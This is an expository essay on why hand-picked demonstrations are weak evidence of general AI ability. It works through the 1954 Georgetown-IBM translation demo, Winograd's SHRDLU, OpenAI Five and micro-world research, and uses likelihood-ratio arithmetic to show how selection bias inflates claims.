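# How claims of general ability drawn from hand-picked AI demonstrations have fared, and what follows for alignment proposals

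## What a demonstration can and cannot show

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have presented their systems through demonstrations since the field began in the 1950s. A demonstration shows a system working on a small number of cases, either live, on film or as a transcript in a paper. The people who built the system usually choose the cases, and they or their audience often conclude that it would do equally well on many cases that nobody saw. Some of these conclusions were badly wrong and others were right. The same inference now comes up with alignment proposals, which are methods meant to make an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, or to detect when it does not. Researchers sometimes test their proposals only on examples they chose themselves.

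Most of the systems discussed here are either hand-written symbolic programs or neural networks. In a symbolic program, a programmer writes facts as symbols ("B1 is a block", "B2 supports B3") and explicit rules for drawing conclusions from them. The program can handle little beyond what its rules cover.

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training gradually changes these values until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Because nobody writes the rules by hand, people can't simply look up which inputs the network will handle. Language models are neural networks that learn by predicting text and can then answer questions and carry out tasks.

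### A short exchange about pyramids

*A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) includes a long dialogue between a person and SHRDLU, a symbolic program that moved toy blocks on a simulated table. At one point the person asks whether a block can support a pyramid, and the program prints YES. When asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it prints I DON'T KNOW. The person then tells it to stack up two pyramids. The simulated arm tries and fails, and the program prints I CAN'T.

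The dialogue shows that the program once produced these three replies, but not that it grasped what "support" means or sensed where its own knowledge stopped. According to Winograd's notes beside the dialogue, the program answered YES because a search of the scene found a pyramid resting on a block, and I DON'T KNOW because a search for a pyramid resting on a pyramid found nothing. The program had no way of examining its own procedures, although these determined what it could and could not do. Later in the paper, Winograd warns that the surface of a program's output can deceive, because a carefully chosen problem may let a simple special-purpose solution succeed.

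The program could soundly answer YES by searching for an example, because one pyramid on one block proves that a block can support a pyramid. That example doesn't show whether most or all blocks can, and finding no example wouldn't show that none can. Similarly, a demonstration can show readers that a system succeeded in one case, but not that it would succeed in most or all cases, and the lack of a demonstration doesn't show that the system would fail.

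### Existence, rate and worst case

An example is hand-picked when the people making a claim also chose the input, the output or both. A generality claim holds that a system or method works across a much wider range of cases than those shown. Winograd made one in the abstract of *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, his 1971 report on the same program, where he wrote that the system answers questions and carries out commands "in normal English dialog". Robustness is continued success when inputs are changed, unusual, or picked by someone who wants the system to fail. A system may have either property without the other. A chatbot might handle ordinary requests on a thousand subjects and still fail under a hostile user, while a sorting routine that never fails can do only one task.

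The evidence needed for a claim about a system also depends on how much the claim asserts. An existence claim asserts only that something can happen at least once, so one example establishes it, provided the thing really happened and nobody gave hidden help. The example can be hand-picked. If an expert has declared a task impossible for machines, one machine doing it once proves the expert wrong, however long its builders searched for the case. Likewise, a single bad output proves that the system can produce bad outputs.

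A rate claim asserts that something happens in a stated share of cases. For this the author needs a representative sample, and before that a statement of what the sample represents. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define the generality of a model M as its expected performance over an environment of tasks:

E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is the model's score on task t, between 0 and 1, and Q is the probability distribution from which the tasks are drawn. A loose claim of generality, such as "The system handles ordinary English", specifies neither Q nor a score, so no result could count against it. Dhar and colleagues add that two models with the same average score may fail on very different tasks, one only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model would want to know which tasks it fails.

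A worst-case claim is that no input within a stated range causes failure. An author can sometimes prove this. A proof that a sorting algorithm is correct covers every list of numbers, and an exhaustive search covers every position in noughts and crosses. Without a proof, the author has to rely on a determined search for failures, and its value depends on who searched and how hard. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes the case of OpenAI Five, a neural network that OpenAI trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players. OpenAI then opened it to the public, and within days players who were not champions had found strategies that beat it reliably. Its wins against champions were therefore poor evidence that no winning strategy against it existed, though they were good evidence of its skill in the games those champions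 chose to play.

### What twenty successes are worth

A likelihood ratio gives the strength of a demonstration as evidence for generality:

P(examples shown | system is general) / P(examples shown | system is narrow)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the audience would see these examples if the system were general, divided by the probability that they would see them if it were narrow. A reader multiplies the odds they gave to "general" before the demonstration by this ratio to get the odds they should give it afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

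Suppose that a general system succeeds on 95% of the cases in some range, a narrow one succeeds on 30%, and a paper shows twenty successes. If the twenty cases are a random draw from the range and nobody dropped any, the general system had a 0.95²⁰ chance of passing them all, or about 36%. The narrow system's chance was 0.3²⁰, or roughly one in 29 billion. The result therefore favours the general system by a factor of about ten billion, which is enough to rule out the narrow one. Similar success rates are harder to tell apart. A system with a 90% success rate passes twenty random cases about 12% of the time, so the same result favours 95% over 90% by a factor of only three.

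Now suppose the author kept trying cases until twenty succeeded, and printed only those. This takes about 21 attempts on average with the general system and about 67 with the narrow one, and either can be done in an afternoon. Even with a limit of one hundred attempts, the narrow system produces twenty successes about 99% of the time. The probability of getting twenty successes is near 1 for both systems, so the ratio of the two probabilities is also near 1, and the reader learns almost nothing about which system produced the examples.

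Hand-picked examples leave out the denominator, the number of attempts or cases they came from. Twenty successes in 21 attempts would be overwhelming evidence that the system is general, and twenty in 67 would be equally strong evidence that it is narrow, but a report that printed only the successes could look the same in both cases.

*Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* (Kotzen, 2012) retells a story by the physicist Arthur Eddington that illustrates this problem. Someone wants to know whether the fish in a pond are mostly large or mostly small, and uses a net that takes one fish at a time. The net brings up a large fish, but any small fish would have slipped through the holes. Because the net would have brought up a large fish in either case, the catch is not evidence that the fish are mostly large.

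The usual remedy is to take what one knows about the method of observation as given before comparing the hypotheses. Kotzen objects that nobody has given a principled account of what counts as knowledge about the method. It could include the fact that the method brought up a large fish, and if that is taken as given, no catch could be evidence for anything. Demonstrations raise the same difficulty. If a reader takes it as given that the author had twenty successes to show, then the showing was certain even for a program that never works, yet twenty real successes rule such a program out. It seems better to hold fixed only the author's procedure (try cases, keep the successes, print twenty) and ask how probable twenty printed successes were under it. That probability is zero for a program that never works and close to 1 for programs that succeed 30% or 95% of the time. Hand-picked examples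 can therefore be conclusive evidence that a program sometimes works and still be worthless as evidence of how often it does.

Readers often cannot tell whether an author hand-picked the cases, and even a little doubt about this greatly weakens the evidence. Consider the same two systems, and assume that authors are equally likely to hand-pick cases whichever system they have. If there is an even chance that the author picked the twenty successes, the ratio drops from ten billion to about 1.4. It is about 4 if the chance is one in ten, and about 36 if it is one in a hundred. Past a certain point, more successes hardly help, because an author can hand-pick two hundred almost as easily as twenty, so a plain account of where the cases came from adds more to the evidence.

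Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that inferring general intelligence from a correct answer commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because a memorised answer key would give the same answer as a general method. This is correct as a point of deductive logic. Roitblat also holds that tests are of "no value" for finding out how a system succeeds, but that does not follow. An answer key is no use on questions that are not in it, so success on fresh questions is more probable under a general method than under a memorised one. How much more probable depends on how fresh the questions are.

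### Where choice enters

The arithmetic above covers only the author's choice of which inputs to show. Several of the author's other choices, none of them necessarily dishonest, can also make a narrow system look general.

Researchers choose a demonstration's setting before they choose any inputs, so sampling the inputs at random does not correct for the choice of setting. Winograd worked in a micro-world, a deliberately simplified setting. He said nobody could supply a program with everything a person brings to a conversation, so he picked "a tiny bit of the world" and supplied knowledge of that in depth. A random sample of questions from that setting would still be about toy blocks. Similarly, OpenAI Five played a version of Dota 2 with 16 characters, while the full game had over 100.

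Someone then has to put the inputs into a form the system can take. Roitblat describes Kharagorgiev's 2018 work on Bongard problems, puzzles in which a person looks at two groups of six drawings and says what feature sets one group apart. Kharagorgiev turned this open question into a choice between two images and first trained a network on a million drawings made from 24 basic elements. The network then did passably, and Kharagorgiev made clear that this was on the simplified version. Roitblat also discusses a less visible case, a 2024 comparison of doctors with a language model on medical diagnosis. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the instructions they gave the model, and Roitblat argues that they had largely measured the quality of those instructions.

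An author may run the system several times and keep the best output. The author also names the system's parts. SHRDLU kept a record of which goal had led to which action, and Winograd credited it in a note with "some understanding of its own motives". A reader who saw only that phrase would imagine much more than a record of goals. Readers also add their own interpretation. SHRDLU's reply "I DON'T KNOW" reads like a candid answer from someone who has thought about pyramids, but the program gave it because a search had found nothing.

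### Skill and the ability to handle new tasks

Even an honest success rate on a fair sample of some task may not support a claim of generality. Chollet distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire skill at unfamiliar tasks, and argues that measuring the first provides little information about the second.

In people, skill at a task like chess goes together with general ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and whatever let them learn chess would let them learn many other things. Spectators make the same inference about machines, where it fails. Chess programs beat the world champion by searching through trees of possible moves, and neither the programs nor what their builders had learned was of much use beyond similar board games.

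Chollet describes two ways developers can "buy" skill. They can write their own knowledge of the task into the program, as when an engineer works out how to answer one type of intelligence-test question and codes the solution, or they can add training data. His extreme example of the second is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one and repeats the action recorded there. With enough stored situations, the table could master any video game for which unlimited data is available, but it would be useless at everything else.

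Chollet therefore proposes to count as generalisation only success in situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered, and he grades it by how much the new situations differ from the old. The lowest level is handling new examples of a familiar task, such as new photographs of cats and dogs. Chollet calls this "robustness", though it is much weaker than the ability to withstand someone trying to make the system fail. The next level is success across a broad category of related tasks, including in situations the developers could not foresee. The highest is success on entirely new tasks in any field of human activity. Chollet placed the neural networks of 2019 at the lowest level, but the scale does not depend on that judgement, which applies only to systems of that time.

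A held-out test uses cases that the builders did not see during development. If those cases come from the same source as the training examples, the test meets only the lowest of these standards. The higher standards require tasks that the builders did not prepare for.

Dhar and colleagues would drop the search for an underlying ability and measure only how broadly and reliably a model performs. This is enough for a buyer whose tasks won't change, and Chollet agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when people want only the specified task done. The disagreement matters when the tasks change after the test. A success rate on the old tasks then holds for the new ones only if the system's method works on them too. A demonstration rarely reveals that method, although with a hand-written program an outsider could at least look for it in the code.

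## Programs built around the examples they were shown on

In two famous early demonstrations, the researchers shaped the program to fit the examples, which is less visible than picking the inputs a finished program handles best. Knowing the number of failed attempts would not help a reader much, because the builders could keep adjusting the program until it had no failures left. The program in the Georgetown–IBM translation demonstration of 1954 was built almost entirely this way. SHRDLU was partly built this way, and the people who knew the program have left conflicting accounts of it.

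### Sixty Russian sentences

On 7 January 1954 a computer at IBM's headquarters in New York printed English translations of about sixty Russian sentences. The *New York Times* and several other American newspapers put the story on their front pages the next day. Most of their readers had never heard that a computer might translate. The idea for the demonstration came from Leon Dostert, who ran a language institute at Georgetown University. He had gone to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic, and left convinced that a small working experiment would achieve more than further theory. Paul Garvin, a linguist at the institute, worked out the dictionary and rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them.

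In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins pieces the set together from Garvin's later account, press reports and a government report, and counts 61 sentences. Dostert and Garvin took most of them from organic chemistry. These repeated a few patterns with different nouns: "They prepare TNT out of coal", "TNT is prepared out of coal", "Ammonite is prepared out of saltpeter", "Iron is obtained out of ore". The rest dealt with subjects such as law, politics and military affairs, and included "We transmit thoughts by means of speech" and "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning".

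The two men chose sentences to illustrate some problems of Russian grammar, but they avoided many others. Michael Zarechnak, a member of the Georgetown group, later noted that there were no negative sentences, no questions and no sentences with more than one clause, and that nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no words for "a" and "the", so a translator must work out where English needs them, and Garvin included very few sentences whose translations needed them. His dictionary had 250 entries for whole words, stems or endings, and covered only the vocabulary of the chosen sentences.

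### "Magnitude of angle"

Each entry offered one or two English equivalents and up to three numerical codes. The rule code named the rule to apply when the program reached that entry. The other two codes were markers for the rules to find when they worked on neighbouring entries. A choice marker helped a rule pick between two equivalents, and an order marker mostly told it whether to rearrange words. The program had six rules:

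- **Rule 1 (code 110)** swaps two words if the earlier one carries order marker 21. It turned *gyeneral mayor* into "major general".
- **Rule 2 (code 121)** looks at the next item for a choice marker. It takes the first English equivalent if it finds 221 and the second if it finds 222.
- **Rule 3 (code 131)** mostly handles word endings. It looks back for order marker 23. If it finds one, it takes the second equivalent, usually a blank. Otherwise it takes the first, usually a preposition, and moves it in front of the word.
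- **Rule 4 (code 141)** looks back for a choice marker, and takes the first equivalent for 241 and the second for 242.
- **Rule 5 (code 151)** looks ahead for order marker 25, and takes the second equivalent if it finds one. Garvin used it to add "the".
- **Rule 6 (no code)** takes the first equivalent and leaves the order alone.

One of the newspapers' favourite sentences was *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*. The program found these entries for it:

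| Russian entry | English equivalents | Rule code | Choice marker | Order marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | – | – | – |
| ugl- | coal / angle | 121 | – | 25 |
| -a | of / (blank) | 131 | 222 | 25 |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | – | – | – |
| otnoshyenyi- | relation / the relation | 151 | – | – |
| -yem | by / (blank) | 131 | – | – |
| dlyin- | length | – | – | – |
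| -i | of / (blank) | 131 | – | 25 |
| dug- | arc | – | – | – |
| -i | of / (blank) | 131 | – | 25 |
| k | to / for | 121 | – | 23 |
| radyius- | radius | – | 221 | – |
| -u | to / (blank) | 131 | – | – |

The first word had one equivalent and no codes, so the program translated it as "magnitude". It split *ugla* into a stem, *ugl-*, and an ending, *-a*. The stem's code called rule 2, which checked the ending for the code 222 and, since it was there, selected "angle". The ending's code called rule 3, which checked back for a 23. There was none, so the rule selected "of" and put it before the noun. The verb had an entry as a whole word, which the program translated as "is determined".

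At *otnoshyenyi-*, the program followed rule 5 and checked ahead. It found a 25 on the ending of *dlyini*, so it chose "the relation" instead of "relation". The ending *-yem* supplied "by", and the next two nouns became "of length" and "of arc" in the same way as "of angle". For *k*, the program followed rule 2, checked ahead to *radyius-*, found 221 and chose "to". The final ending, *-u*, would normally have supplied another "to", but under rule 3 the program checked back, found the 23 on *k*, and left a blank. The printer produced "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius."

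*Newsweek* and the *New York Herald Tribune* used *ugl-* as their example of a machine choosing the right meaning of an ambiguous word. But as Hutchins points out, *ugl-* is the start of two separate Russian words, *ugla* (a form of the word for "angle") and *uglya* (a form of the word for "coal"). The program had to choose between them only because Garvin had cut both after the same three letters instead of entering them whole.

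The verb *yavlyayetsya* is ambiguous, and the program's handling of it shows how closely Garvin fitted the codes to the sentences. The program translated it as "appears" in the sentence about Vladimir and as "constitutes" in three others, such as "Penal law constitutes an important section of legislation". Rule 4 selected the translation based on a code attached to the preceding word. Garvin had given "Vladimir" the code 241 and "law" the code 242. In "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry", the verb's subject is "science", but the word just before the verb is "compounds", so Garvin gave that word a 242 too. Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery". Under these codes, the program would have used "appears" even in a sentence meaning that Vladimir constitutes an important factor.

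Members of the Georgetown group denied rigging the experiment. They said the program did run and generated its translations from rules based on linguistic principles. Hutchins accepts this for the chemistry sentences. With a larger dictionary, the program could have translated many more chemistry sentences that followed the same patterns. He rejects it for the general sentences, whose entries and codes Garvin had designed for the demonstration. The demonstration therefore showed for the first time that a computer could turn some Russian sentences into readable English by following rules, but it gave almost no evidence about sentences outside the set.

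### From the forecast to ALPAC

Newspapers reported that the experiment used only 250 words and six rules, but reporters couldn't see how closely the codes fitted the sentences. Only twelve sentences appeared in any contemporary report, and nearly all the papers chose the general ones over the repetitive ones about chemistry. Readers therefore saw mainly the sentences that gave the least evidence of what else the program could do. Many reporters were struck that the woman typing in the Russian didn't know the language. This ruled out a human translator at the keyboard, but Garvin, who knew Russian well, had already made the difficult choices when he assigned the codes.

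Dostert called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights, and said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. But he forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machine translation might well be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages. He estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which is about 17 times as many rules as the demonstration used, for 80 times the vocabulary. That could hold only if new words mostly behaved like old ones, and the codes for "Vladimir" and "compounds" suggested that they would not.

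Some people saw the difficulty at once. Neil Macdonald, who described the program in a computing magazine the next month, stressed that a vast amount of work remained. According to *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004), researchers at other institutions objected to doing research through newspapers, to the exaggerated publicity for an incomplete system, and to calling sentences translations when, they said, the computer could only have retrieved them whole from its memory. The trace above shows that this last objection went too far, since the program assembled its output piece by piece.

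Dostert had also wanted to attract money, and he succeeded. The Central Intelligence Agency, through the National Science Foundation, funded a full project at Georgetown with about $400,000 over three years and nearly $1.5 million later. The project's more than twenty researchers studied the coding of the 1954 program for a few months and then abandoned it. They had good reason to extend the program if they could, so their decision is better evidence about its generality than anything in the demonstration.

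The program's small size does not explain this. A Soviet team that had read about the demonstration built its own small English–Russian system by 1956, with 952 English words. It too chose translations by looking at neighbouring words. But the Soviet researchers recorded whether each word was a noun, a verb or an adjective, and kept the grammar separate from the dictionary. Hutchins judges that people could easily expand this system to new subjects. A reader who saw only a few translated sentences from each program could not have known which one could be expanded.

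Hutchins also describes a plainly dishonest demonstration at a 1961 conference in Teddington, England. A company set up by a former Georgetown researcher showed excellent translations from the newspaper *Pravda* but refused every request to try another Russian text. Georgetown University had no part in this, though other researchers often suspected its team of adjusting their systems for demonstrations.

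The agencies funding translation research grew disappointed and set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to consider its prospects. In its 1966 report, ALPAC judged the existing systems too poor and too costly to be worth using, and saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of anything better. One of its main arguments was that the output needed heavy editing before anyone could use it. To illustrate this, it compared a text from a later Georgetown system with sentences that the 1954 program had produced without needing any editing, and called the early results "deceptively encouraging".

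The 1954 demonstration had already led sponsors to expect too much of machine translation, and twelve years later the comparison made the field's progress look like decline. Hutchins objects that the comparison was invalid because the 1954 program was a showcase designed for a small set of sentences, while the later one was a full-scale system. The later system had to translate text that its builders had not chosen. It did so badly, but the 1954 program could not have done it at all.

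### How SHRDLU's parts worked together

Winograd began the 1971 report on SHRDLU with this failure. He wrote that every translation project had met the same obstacle because the computer "didn't know what it was talking about". He gave the example of councilmen who refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution". A translator into French has to choose between a masculine and a feminine "they". Grammar alone doesn't determine the choice, so the translator needs to know that councilmen are more likely to fear violence and demonstrators are more likely to want a revolution. Winograd responded by letting SHRDLU use its knowledge of the blocks at every stage of reading a sentence.

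SHRDLU had a vocabulary of about 200 words and four main parts. The grammar consisted of a few large programs that looked for the basic units of English, such as clauses and noun groups ("a big red block"). The meaning routines turned each unit into instructions. The planner, a cut-down version of Carl Hewitt's programming language PLANNER, carried out these instructions by searching a list of facts or breaking a goal into smaller goals. The block model supplied the facts about the scene and the procedures for actions such as grasping.

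Winograd's main innovation was to interpret phrases during parsing instead of waiting until the whole sentence had been parsed. As soon as the grammar had found a likely phrase, it called a meaning routine, which could call the planner to check whether the phrase made sense in the current scene. If it didn't, the grammar could go back and try another reading.

The published dialogue opens with the request "Pick up a big red block". The grammar identifies a command containing the noun group "a big red block". A meaning routine turns the noun group into a search for an object that is a block, is red and is big, and the word "a" means that any such object will do. The definition of "pick up" is a small program that checks whether the speaker means one object or several. For several, as in "Pick up all of your toys", it would put them away in the box. For one block, it sets the planner the goal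 of grasping it and raising the hand. The chosen red block has a green one on top, so the planner needs the block model's procedure for clearing an object, which finds and removes whatever rests on it, repeating until nothing is left. The planner finds a free space, moves the green block there and grasps the red block. The program then prints "OK".

A later request, "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", depends on context. It could mean that a blue pyramid now on a block should go into the box, or that the pyramid should go onto a block already in the box. The grammar first tries "the blue pyramid on the block" as a single noun group. Because the phrase begins with "the", a meaning routine searches the scene for the object it refers to. The search finds no blue pyramid on a block, so the grammar tries again with "the blue pyramid" alone. It then reads "on the block in the box" as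 the destination, and the planner moves the pyramid there. If the scene had contained a blue pyramid on a block, the first reading would have passed this check.

The program could also use the conversation as context. Early in the dialogue the person types "Grasp the pyramid", and the program replies that it does not understand which pyramid the person means, since the scene contains three. Three turns later the person asks "What is the pyramid supported by?" The program can answer because it has just listed the blue pyramid among the contents of the box, and it keeps a record of what has been mentioned and when.

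The person could also add words. When the person first typed "steeple", the program replied that it did not know the word. The person then defined a steeple as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid. Asked whether the scene contained any steeples, the program printed NO, and when told to build one it cleared a cube and stacked the pieces. It used the same definition to recognise steeples and to plan how to build one. Winograd's program could use its definitions in requests that he had not written them for, whereas Garvin's codes only recorded what to print next to particular words.

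### What Winograd claimed, and what others made of it

Winograd claimed more for SHRDLU's command of English than for its knowledge. He wrote that he would not try to make it understand arbitrary sentences about unknown subjects, and he conceded in the 1973 account that its methods for working out a speaker's meaning "touch only the tiniest bit of the relevant knowledge". But he held that the language programs did not depend on any special subject and that people had already adapted them to other uses. The grammar seemed to him flexible enough to handle as much of the complexity of English as he and his colleagues wanted.

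He also said the grammar should let a person "with no knowledge of the system" type any reasonable sentence within the vocabulary and expect the program to understand it. This is close to a worst-case claim, and it describes a fair test, in which strangers type sentences and someone counts the failures. A dialogue prepared by the program's author could not replace that test.

Others made stronger claims, both for and against the program. According to the online magazine The Outline, it made Winograd "an authentic star" of the field. Plebe and Perconti (2021), in *The Early Shaping of Cognitive Science by Artificial Intelligence*, call SHRDLU's world "outrageously rarefied", but still count the program as a major breakthrough whose linguistic competence suggested that it "actually 'understood'" the questions. They quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who admired Winograd's work but denied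 that its real contribution was a psychologically realistic speaker of English. As late as 1997, an employee of the software company Semaphore marvelled that AI seemed not to have got much further since. Britain's Lighthill report, however, cited SHRDLU as an example of methods that would not extend to wider subjects. None of these judgements rested on a count of how often the program understood a new sentence.

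### How Winograd prepared the dialogue

In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), Winograd said that he had "very carefully worked through" the famous dialogue "line by line". He said there was "some probability" that the program would answer a question that was not in the dialogue, and that it would probably answer one reasonably close in form and content to a question that was. But he had never tried to make the program ready for someone else to use, and nobody had pressed him to. He said the pressure was for something to demonstrate. He thought that AI had suffered a good deal from this, because it led to "Potemkin villages", systems that looked good in the demonstration but had too little structure behind them to work more generally.

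This and his 1973 statement that the dialogue made no use of "specially included patterns" can both be true. A programmer can write only general rules but test them on one conversation, fixing each fault it reveals. The finished program then contains no rule made for a single sentence, but it works reliably only on sentences close to those that guided the repairs. By Winograd's account, SHRDLU was such a program. It was much less closely tied to its examples than the Georgetown program, but it fell far short of the standard he had set for strangers at the terminal.

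*SHRDLU resurrection* (2002), a web page of recollections from people who used the program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives a different account. It quotes Dave McDonald, Winograd's first research student there, who recalled that in the rush before the thesis defence Winograd had corrected the machine-level code directly and never copied the changes back into his source text. The source therefore differed slightly from the program that had run, so the students kept a copy of the running program exactly as Winograd had left it and used that whenever they could.

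McDonald also insisted that the original "ran like a top and never broke", and that the version he and others rewrote around 1972 was "utterly robust". Henry Baker, who saw SHRDLU running at MIT, remembered that it crashed "a lot". Vaughan Pratt could not get it to respond sensibly in 1974, and blamed decay in the software. They probably disagree partly because they saw the program at different times. The computer's operating system kept changing and the saved copy became less compatible with it, so people who came later saw a worse program. McDonald may also have meant only that the program did not crash, even if it failed to interpret much of what people typed. Pratt added that Michael Fischer, one of the three readers of Winograd's thesis, never got to try the program.

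### Rerunning the dialogue in 2025

Hesse (2025), in *SHRDLU*, tested several programs on the dialogue from Winograd's website and scored each out of 41, with one point per correct response. One of them, TWDEMO, still runs on an emulator of the old computer. It replays recorded text and block movements, though it looks like the original SHRDLU at work. The recording comes from real SHRDLU output, but the surviving source code reproduces only part of it.

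| Program | Score out of 41 | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWDEMO (recorded replay) | 40 | unknown | unknown |
| Lisp version of the surviving source | 13 | about $0 | about 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 13 | $0.16 | 24 min |
| GPT-5.1 | 32 | $15.69 | 1 h 14 min |
| GPT-5 Pro | 38 | $94.96 | 5 h 26 min |

The Lisp version was a student project to translate the surviving code for modern computers, and its score of 13 does not measure the original SHRDLU. Hesse suspects that the students started from a faulty version of the source. Some requests also make sense only if the program has carried out earlier ones, so one early failure can cost several points. *SHRDLU resurrection* tried the same translation and found it brittle and easy to crash, but reported that it handled a large portion of the classic sentences and many reasonable variations. Rephrasing often helped. For instance, the translation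 accepted the request to stack several blocks once the user left out "will you please", although it then stacked only two.

Hesse gave OpenAI's GPT language models a written description of the scene and the same basic actions that SHRDLU had (moving the hand, grasping and letting go). GPT-5 Pro scored within two points of the recording but took about eight minutes per request, while Winograd reported an average of 10 or 15 seconds for SHRDLU. Hesse ran each program only once and calls the scoring "a bit ad-hoc", so small differences between scores mean little.

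The scores also mean different things for different programs. Winograd had worked on SHRDLU until it could get through this conversation, so we would expect it to score 40 whether or not it could do anything else. Nobody built GPT-5 Pro to talk about blocks, so its 38 is better evidence of a wider ability, although the dialogue has been in print for half a century and was very probably in the model's training data, which weakens that evidence. A new conversation about the same blocks would be a fairer test for the GPT models. Nobody can now measure how the original SHRDLU would have done in a conversation with a stranger, because the surviving source doesn't reproduce the whole dialogue.

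### The case for SHRDLU

SHRDLU's defenders can grant all of this and still say the program did something new. Winograd argued that most earlier work had dealt with one component of language at a time, such as a parser or a model of how word meanings connect. Question-answering programs had to handle the whole process, but they accepted only a narrow range of English. Some made limited use of meaning to guide parsing, whereas SHRDLU used it at every level. McDonald thought its parser would still be competitive as an architecture decades later, and credited SHRDLU with defining the idea that the meaning of a word or phrase can be a procedure to carry out. *SHRDLU resurrection* found few later projects as ambitious or as general.

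The claim is only that it is possible for one program to combine grammar, meaning and reasoning about a scene so that each corrects the others. The request about the block in the box is enough to support that, even though Winograd chose the sentence and had rehearsed it. The important evidence is how the program reached the right reading, and he published that method in detail for others to examine and rebuild. Some patches went unrecorded, so the published code was not quite the code that ran. This weakens the evidence a little, but the method does not depend on those patches.

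Winograd came to think that the method would not lead much further. In answers that *SHRDLU resurrection* printed in 2004, he said that trying to extend the program beyond its small world had shown him its limits and led him toward the philosophical views he later developed with Fernando Flores. He saw "fundamental gulfs" between how SHRDLU worked and how human brains work, and thought the science needed to cross them might take decades or more. Language models can now hold open-ended conversations in English, but they learned from text, and nobody built them by extending a program like SHRDLU.

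## Why methods from small worlds did not extend

Winograd's colleagues at MIT expected researchers to extend programs like SHRDLU. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran the laboratory there, proposed in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (1972) to build programs for a series of micro-worlds, understand each one thoroughly, and then learn how to "knit them together". Nobody managed the last step because of two obstacles, which critics at the time often treated as one. The number of possible situations grows very fast as a world gets bigger, and a small world leaves out the background knowledge that people rely on everywhere else.

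### The plan to simplify first and widen later

People often asked Minsky and Papert why their laboratory worked on special problems such as machine vision when its goal was to understand intelligence in general. They replied that researchers in a young science do best to understand a few problems deeply, or they risk "fruitless periods of speculations and generalities". They could not imagine anyone thinking the resulting ideas applied only to pictures and mechanical structures.

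Minsky and Papert compared their plan to the way an engineer analyses a physical system. The engineer first assumes that every part is perfectly rigid and that there is no friction. The equations then give an absurd answer, such as infinite resistance to vibration at one frequency. An experienced engineer knows that this usually means there is a real resonance near that frequency, so they build a second model with some damping and trust it only there. Minsky and Papert called each of these models a micro-world, a "fairyland" where almost every statement would be false in the real world. They wanted programs that could use many such models without being misled by them.

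The engineer can do this only by knowing what each model leaves out and when to stop trusting it, and none of the models contains that knowledge. Minsky and Papert called this difficulty a central problem for the field. In 1972 they had working programs for small worlds but only a plan for moving to larger ones.

### Evans's analogy program

One of their best examples was a program that Thomas Evans wrote in 1964 to solve a type of puzzle found in intelligence tests. The puzzle shows drawings A, B and C and asks which of several other drawings relates to C as B relates to A. Minsky and Papert summarised the method in four steps:

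1. Describe A and C using relations such as "inside", "left of" and "bigger than".
2. Change the description of A until it describes B.
3. Describe that change.
4. Apply the same change to the description of C. If the result fits one of the answers much better than the others, choose it. Otherwise, start again with different descriptions.

In their example, a big circle moves down from A to B, and C contains a big triangle. The change "move the big circle down" cannot apply to C, which has no big circle. "Move the big figure down" applies to both A and C and gives the right answer.

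Minsky and Papert reported that the program did about as well on standard tests as fifteen-year-old children, which surprised many people. They also said that it handled only one kind of problem, did not improve with experience and was not a complete model of general intelligence. They still considered it a "necessary and important step", because analogy is a vital part of thinking.

The comparison with fifteen-year-olds was sound evidence of how well the program solved the puzzles, and better evidence than a dialogue its author had rehearsed, but it was little evidence about analogy in general. Minsky and Papert argued that choosing the right relations was not a serious problem, since a person describing such drawings soon runs out of phrases after "inside of", "mirror-image of" and a few others. That is true of test drawings, but someone comparing a strike with a siege has no such short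 list to choose from.

Two other programs from the laboratory show how hard it would be to join such programs together. Patrick Winston's program learned from four examples that an arch is a block resting on two upright blocks that do not touch. In SHRDLU's world, an object could have only one support, whatever lay directly below its centre of gravity. Minsky and Papert pointed out that under this rule a simple bridge had no support, so Winston's definition of an arch could never be true there. Both programs dealt with toy blocks, so they should have been about the easiest pair to join, but someone would first have had to rewrite one program's definition of "support". Minsky and Papert conceded that changing one of their programs to do something new "almost always requires major revisions and redesign".

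### How fast the arrangements multiply

Take some blocks with different labels, and count the ways to stack them on a table, ignoring where on the table each tower stands. Three blocks can all lie on the table (1 way), form a tower of two with one block left over (6 ways), or form a single tower (6 ways), which makes 13. For n blocks in k towers, one can line the blocks up in any of n! orders and cut the line into k pieces in C(n−1, k−1) ways. The order of the towers does not matter, so one then divides by k!. Adding up the results for every possible number of towers gives the total:

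Σ (n!/k!) · C(n−1, k−1), for k from 1 to n

| Blocks | Arrangements |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 501 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 |

Adding an eleventh block multiplies the number of possible arrangements by 14. Researchers call this kind of growth the combinatorial explosion, and it soon makes a program that tries every arrangement useless.

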